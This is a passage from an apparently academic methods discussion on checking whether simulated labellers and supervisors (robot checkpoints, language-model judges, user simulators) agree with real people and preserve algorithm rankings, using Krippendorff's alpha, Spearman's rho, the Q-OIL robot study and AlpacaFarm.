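D<sub>o</sub> is how often two raters disagree, and D<sub>e</sub> is how often they would disagree by chance. Two people on the same panel agreed on 67.6% of pairs on average, so D<sub>o</sub> was 0.324. With two equally common answers, D<sub>e</sub> is about 0.5, which gives an α of 0.35.

| Panel | All 150 pairs | 104 filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 0.350 | 0.383 |
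| Two people and the constructed label | 0.372 | 0.496 |

Across all 150 pairs, the substitution made little difference. The rise of 0.022 is smaller than the variation caused by the choice of which person's label to replace. The larger rise on the filtered pairs is less informative, because the filter kept only pairs where two language models' labels matched the constructed label. This removed many pairs where people would also have disagreed with it. Testing a checkpoint only on clips where another model's label matched the checkpoint's would inflate the result in the same way.

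The constructed label came from an instruction to a language model, not from a policy's value estimates, so the numbers don't measure how well a checkpoint would do. Researchers could easily apply the same procedure to a checkpoint. They would need a few people to judge the same set of clips, and the checkpoint's labels for those clips.

Simulated and human labellers need to judge the same clips for their labels to be comparable. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead compared language models trained on human preferences with others trained on artificial preferences that cost the same. For one task, $1,000 would buy about 770 human comparisons or 98,000 artificial ones, and the artificial data also contained different conversations and responses. The experiment can help someone decide which data to buy, but it offers little evidence about simulated labellers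 because it can't separate the effect of who gave the labels from the effects of the amount and content of the data.

The paper does include a small test on shared items. Two of its authors and a language model each judged the same 50 pairs of responses for two tasks:

| Raters | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| The model and one person | 72% | 78% |
| The model and the other person | 76% | 66% |

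With 50 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 6 points, so the model's agreement with people can't be clearly distinguished from people's agreement with each other. This model only scored the finished systems. A different model produced the training labels, and Banerjee and colleagues checked that one for self-consistency, which was about 90%. Self-consistency would be an even weaker test of a checkpoint, because a frozen value network always gives the same clip the same value.

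### Using the substitution test on a checkpoint

A labeller can pass the test and still have a serious weakness. Suppose three people compare pairs of clips of a robot arm, and each independently picks the better clip 80% of the time. Any two of them will agree on 68% of pairs, so α is 0.36 if the first and second clips are chosen equally often. Now suppose a checkpoint judges every pair correctly except the 20% that show a tilted part, which it always gets wrong. It also agrees with each person on 68% of pairs, so replacing a person with the checkpoint leaves α at 0.36. But a learner trained on the checkpoint's labels would get the wrong label for every pair that shows a tilted part.

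The researcher would see the weakness by running the test on those pairs separately. The checkpoint would agree with each person on only 20% of them, and α would fall from 0.36 to −0.28. The test is therefore worth repeating for each stage of a task and for any situation in which the checkpoint often fails.

In the same example, a perfect labeller would raise α to 0.52, because it makes none of the errors that cause people to disagree. A rise in α may therefore mean that the labeller is too accurate, not that it behaves more like a person. A researcher who wants realistic labels would then have to add errors that resemble people's.

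The test could also be useful for the timing of interventions, which none of these studies examined. The progress-aware gate described earlier predicted human takeovers with an F1 of 0.27, but there is no human score to compare this with, because each participant in that pilot supervised a separate learner and no two people saw the same behaviour. A researcher could show the recordings to several new people and ask each to mark when they would take over. The gate's 0.27 would be fairly good if one person's marks predicted another's with an F1 of 0.35, but if that figure were 0.8, the gate would be a poor substitute for any of them.

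## Checking whether the ranking of algorithms survives with real people

A researcher who develops learning algorithms mainly needs to know which one to use. Suppose algorithm A reaches 80% success with a simulated labeller and algorithm B reaches 60%. If they would reach 65% and 50% with people, the simulation overestimated both, but A is still the right choice. The researcher would choose wrongly only if B did better with people. A simulated labeller can therefore be useful even when its labels or takeovers differ noticeably from people's. Researchers can check whether the ranking holds by testing the same algorithms with simulated and human feedback and comparing the resulting rankings.

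### Spearman's ρ

The usual measure of rank agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. For n algorithms without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between algorithm i's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0.

With six algorithms, the denominator is 6 × 35 = 210. If two adjacent algorithms swap places, each has a d of 1, the squares add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.943. If the winner drops to third place and the next two each move up one, the squares add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and ρ is 0.829.

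Swapping the top two algorithms gives 0.943, and so does swapping the bottom two, although only the top swap changes which algorithm the researcher would recommend. The formula also doesn't account for the size of the gaps, so swapping two algorithms at 81% and 80% has the same effect as swapping two at 80% and 40%.

Six algorithms can be ranked in 720 orders, so a random order has a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human ranking exactly. Five more orders differ from the human ranking by a single swap of neighbours, so the chance of a Spearman correlation of 0.943 or higher is 6 in 720, or 0.8%. With only three algorithms, one random order in six would match exactly. Even eight can be too few to rank close competitors reliably. *UXBench* (2026) compares an automatic score with human ratings for eight language models that criticise interface designs, and treats close rankings as suggestive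 because the correlation is calculated from only eight points.

### Four people and six algorithms

Teegavarapu and colleagues ran this kind of test on a checkpoint labeller. Four people each supervised six algorithms on Lift and Can, which took 48 training runs. Each run lasted 8,000 steps on Lift or 12,000 on Can. The algorithms use corrections in different ways:

| Algorithm | What it does with corrections |
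|---|---|
| Q-OIL | Adds a bonus for steps under the supervisor's control, and also imitates the corrections |
| Q-OIL without imitation | Adds the bonus only |
| BC+RL | Learns from the task reward and imitates the corrections, without a bonus |
| HG-DAgger | Only imitates the corrections |
| HIL | Stores the corrections with its own experience and learns from the task reward |
| RLIF | Treats each takeover as a sign that the step before it was bad |

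The researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors, one for each gate described earlier (PAM, action suboptimality and random), using several random seeds.

With the PAM gate, the algorithms ranked in the same order as with real people (ρ = 1.0). The other two gates changed the order. HIL did better under random takeovers and worse under the action-suboptimality gate, which favoured HG-DAgger. With real supervisors, HIL and RLIF failed to learn in the steps available, while HG-DAgger learned something but fell behind. The researchers attribute this to HG-DAgger's reliance on imitating imperfect corrections.

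The paper doesn't explain why the action-suboptimality gate helped HG-DAgger. A plausible reason is that this gate hands over control when the robot's own action is bad, so the checkpoint's action is more likely to be an improvement, and HG-DAgger, which imitates every correction, has fewer bad ones to copy. People in the pilot study, by contrast, often took over when their own action was no better than the robot's.

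### How much a perfect score proves

A perfect match is weaker evidence than a 1 in 720 chance would suggest, because some of the six algorithms are related. Two are versions of the researchers' own method, and BC+RL is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero. If it was clear beforehand that these three would beat the others, only 6 × 6 = 36 orders were possible. HIL and RLIF both failed with people, so luck may have decided which came last. If their order doesn't count, 18 possibilities remain, and the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 18. But the order can't have been entirely obvious, because two simulated supervisors got it wrong.

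The human ranking is also uncertain because each algorithm had only eight runs with people. If success varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two algorithms would have a standard error of √(15²/8 + 15²/8), or 7.5 points. Two algorithms whose true success rates differed by 5 points would then be ranked in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. With several close pairs, even a perfect simulation would often fail to match the human ranking. A perfect match suggests that most of the gaps were large or that the match was partly luck.

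The length of training matters too. HIL might have overtaken other algorithms with more steps, and on one real-robot task the researchers had to train some of the rival methods for longer before they succeeded. The human ranking therefore shows which algorithms learn quickly from people, and it could differ after 100,000 steps, the length of the paper's main simulated runs.

The test was demanding in one respect, because the researchers had fitted PAM to recordings of people supervising only one of the six algorithms, HIL. However, the recordings already included the test's tasks, Lift and Can. The paper doesn't report whether any of the four supervisors had taken part in the pilot that supplied those recordings.

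All three simulated supervisors took their corrections from the same kind of checkpoint and drew the length of each takeover from the same human data, so the differences between their rankings come from the gates. The result supports PAM over the other two gates but does not test the choice of checkpoint. With PAM, a noisy expert or another checkpoint with 60% success might have reproduced the human order equally well, or changed it. The same paper's test of different skill levels suggests that the corrective policy matters, since imitation did much better when the corrections were perfect.

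A researcher could fill this gap without more human sessions, because the human ranking already exists. Combining three gates with three corrective policies gives nine simulated supervisors, and testing each with six algorithms, two tasks and three seeds takes 324 simulated runs. All the gates should control the robot for the same share of the time. PAM's published settings suggest that it may have stepped in far more often than people did, so some of the differences between the gates could come from how much they helped rather than when they did.

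### How an inaccurate gate can rank algorithms correctly

PAM reproduced the human order although it predicted individual takeovers poorly. The two results are compatible, because a ranking depends on differences between algorithms. Let e<sub>A</sub> be the error that the simulation makes about algorithm A's success rate, and e<sub>B</sub> its error about B's. Then

$$J_A^{\text{sim}} - J_B^{\text{sim}} = \left(J_A^{\text{human}} - J_B^{\text{human}}\right) + (e_A - e_B)$$

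If a simulation's errors are the same for two algorithms, they cancel out in the comparison. Unequal errors can also leave the ranking intact. If algorithm A reaches 70% with people and algorithm B reaches 50%, and the simulation underestimates them by 15 and 20 points, its results of 55% and 30% are badly wrong but in the right order. Smaller errors can reverse the ranking when the algorithms are closer. If A reaches 60% with people and B reaches 55%, and the simulation underestimates A by 4 points and overestimates B by 3, it gives 56% and 58% and incorrectly ranks B first.

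Many of a gate's errors probably affect all the algorithms similarly. If the gate fires a second early, the learner still gets help with roughly the same problem, and over thousands of steps it sees roughly the same mix of corrections. But RLIF learns from the timing of the takeover, so unrealistic timing could harm it more than HIL, which only stores the corrections.

Close rankings are the hardest to trust. *GAUGE* (2026), which examines simulated users in tests of language-model agents, reports that a ranking can be highly valid overall but still order near-equal candidates unreliably. These are often the candidates researchers most need help choosing between.

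A labeller can rank well without closely resembling people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six language-model simulators on 351 sessions in which real people had worked with agents on things like web apps and games. One simulator behaved most like the users, but a different one gave the ranking of agents that best matched a reference ranking.

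They also deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways, such as changing the user's goal or making the user give up early, and checked whether existing quality measures detected the damage. One change made the simulated user excuse a particular agent's errors. This shifted the agents' ranks, but none of the three existing sets of measures detected it. These simulators converse with finished agents and are not checkpoints, so the result applies here only by inference. A checkpoint could similarly favour one of the competing algorithms, without being instructed to, if that algorithm had produced the checkpoint and its learners could copy the checkpoint's movements more easily.

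### A larger test with language models

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) validated simulated labellers in *AlpacaFarm* by ranking methods that train a language model from pairwise preferences. Their labellers were commercial language models prompted to pick the better of two responses, so this evidence is also only indirect for checkpoints. They trained and judged some methods twice, once with simulated preferences throughout and once with crowd workers' preferences. They scored each method by how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time (the win rate).

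| Method | Learns from preferences? | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | Yes | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | Yes | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | No | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | No | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | Yes | 36.6% | 37.9% |

PPO, best-of-1024 and expert iteration start by fitting a reward function to the preferences. PPO then trains the model to produce responses with higher predicted reward. Best-of-1024 generates 1,024 responses and returns the one with the highest predicted reward, and expert iteration trains the model on responses selected this way. Binary FeedME trains the model on the preferred response from each pair, without a reward function.

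The paper's main correlation is 0.98, but this includes ready-made models such as GPT-4, which people preferred to Davinci003 about 70% of the time, and a LLaMA model not trained to follow instructions, which they preferred 6.5% of the time. Almost any sensible judge would put those two at opposite ends of the ranking. Without the ready-made models, ρ is 0.94, the value when two rankings of six methods differ only by swapping one pair of neighbours.

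The two models that swapped places were supervised and never learned from preferences, so their reversal comes from the judges, not the training labels. It may also be chance, because people put one ahead by 3.6 points with a standard error of about 2.4. The four methods that did use preferences came out in the same order in both rankings. Four methods would match by chance 1 time in 24, so the evidence about learning from simulated preferences is good but weaker than the 0.98 figure implies. All the trained models also started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the instructions were simple, single requests.

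Two other methods did poorly during development, so they were never tested with people. This saved money, but it also means the study can't show whether a good method was wrongly rejected because of its results in simulation.

For 1,000 pairs, human labels cost $300, the simulated judges used for evaluation cost $12 (25 times less), and the simulated labels used for training cost $6 (50 times less). The training labels were half the price of the evaluation labels because half of them were chosen by coin toss, without querying a language model. A coin toss matches the intended label half the time, so this flips 25% of the labels.

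Dubois and colleagues added these errors to reproduce a problem called over-optimisation. A fitted reward function is only an approximation, and a method that optimises it too far eventually exploits its mistakes. With human labels, win rates first rose and then fell as the methods scored higher on the fitted reward function. The same happened with the noisy simulated labels, which came from a pool of 13 differently prompted labellers.

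When a single GPT-4 labeller supplied the preferences, win rates didn't fall. Best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO with this labeller, but PPO was better with human labels. The GPT-4 labeller agreed with people slightly more often than the pool did, so choosing the simulated labeller with the highest agreement would have led to the wrong method.

The researchers then tested whether the decline came from using a pool of labellers or from flipping labels. There was no decline with the pool of 13 labellers and no flips, while adding flips to the single GPT-4 labeller produced most of the decline. They tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that caused over-optimisation. The simulated decline is therefore partly a result of tuning, and not an independent prediction of what happens with people.

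By inference, a checkpoint's value network could share the fault of the single GPT-4 labeller, because it always gives the same clip the same label. A reward function fitted to such consistent labels might withstand more training than one fitted to human labels. This would favour algorithms that optimise the reward aggressively.

The noisy simulated labels were useful for choosing a method but were poor training data for a model that people would use. When people judged the results, PPO trained on these labels won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% won by the model it started from. PPO trained on the single GPT-4 labeller's preferences won 50%, and PPO trained on human preferences won 55%.

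### A validation procedure

Before collecting any human data, the researcher should write down the claim and how the algorithms will be ranked, including the tasks, the number of training steps, the measure of success and the smallest gap that matters. Otherwise, the researcher can keep trying comparisons until one shows a match. For example, three gates and three measures of success give nine correlations. If the simulated and human rankings of six algorithms were unrelated, and the nine correlations were independent, there would be about a 7% chance that at least one correlation reached 0.943.

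The next step is to fit the labeller on some people and test it on others. The researcher has to split the data by person, because moments from the same session share the supervisor's habits. With recordings of eight people, the researcher can fit the gate on seven, test it on the eighth, and repeat this for each person. If the labeller is meant to work on new tasks, the researcher should also hold out a task. After that, the labeller's settings must stay fixed, because adjusting them until the rankings match would make the match meaningless.

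The human study needs to include only the algorithm that won in simulation, its closest rivals, and any algorithm that may have lost because of something unrealistic in the simulated labeller. Each person should supervise all of these in a random order, so that a patient or skilled supervisor helps them all equally and no algorithm consistently benefits from the supervisors' practice on the others.

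Small studies can confirm only large differences. Suppose the gap between two algorithms varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 points. A researcher would need about 20 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average gap of 10 points. With four people, the gap would have to be well over 20 points for the same chance of detection.

To see how much a ranking depends on who took part, the researcher can resample the participants. Here are invented results for four people:

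| Person | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| 3 | 75% | 70% | +5 |
| 4 | 55% | 70% | −15 |

A leads by 5 points on average, so a simulation that also favoured A would seem to have ranked the algorithms correctly. The researcher draws four people at random from this list, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference again. There are 256 equally likely draws. A leads in 75% of them, B leads in 19%, and the rest are ties, so four people are too few to say that A is better. Resampling individual runs or time steps instead would make the result look more certain than it is, because it leaves out how much the next supervisor might differ from these four. The simulated ranking needs to be checked in the same way, by resampling random seeds instead of people.

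Finally, the researcher should report every pair of algorithms that changed places, with the size of the gap under both kinds of feedback, so that readers can tell a reversal between near-equals from one that would change their decision. Reporting how much success a person would lose by trusting the simulation also helps. In the language-model study, someone who trusted the single GPT-4 labeller would have chosen best-of-1024 over PPO and lost 4.4 percentage points in human win rate (50.7% against 55.1%).

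### Which claims need human evidence

The amount of human evidence a study needs depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

| Claim | What has to carry over to people | Human evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The software works | The format of the feedback | None |
| A component helps | The direction of one difference | A check, if the component depends on how people behave |
| A is better than B | The order of two different algorithms | A study of the leading algorithms |
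| A succeeds 80% of the time | The success rate itself | A study under the intended conditions |
| A saves a third of people's time | How people behave and how long they take | Measurements of people's time |

If a learner ignores corrections because of a bug, any simulated labeller that gives corrections can reveal it. Ablations are safer than most comparisons because the two versions differ mainly in one component, so the labeller's errors are more likely to cancel out. They can still fail when that component responds to something people do but the labeller doesn't, such as calling two clips equally good.

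In an ablation with real people, Teegavarapu and colleagues removed Q-OIL's imitation of corrections and found that imitation made learning faster and less variable on the longer task. They tested Q-OIL's separate value estimates only with simulated supervisors, but that result is still fairly convincing because the problem these estimates prevent would arise with any supervisor.

Absolute success rates are harder to carry over to real people than rankings are. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that changing the language model that simulated the user shifted the same agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. It concludes that simulators remain valuable for broad comparisons of models, but that claims about real users need separate tests with people.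 In the study by Dubois and colleagues, the simulation got the overall order nearly right but underestimated PPO's win rate by 8 points and overestimated ChatGPT's by about the same amount.

Claims about human effort are the hardest to support by simulation, because the researcher decides how readily the simulated person steps in. Even with real people, the measured saving depends on how effort is counted. When Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, the supervisor took over 36 times with BC+RL and 17 times with Q-OIL, which is 53% fewer. The share of steps under human control fell by only 28%, from 25.2% to 18.1%. Neither figure includes the time the supervisor spent watching and resetting the scene between attempts, so a claim about hours saved would require timing the whole session.
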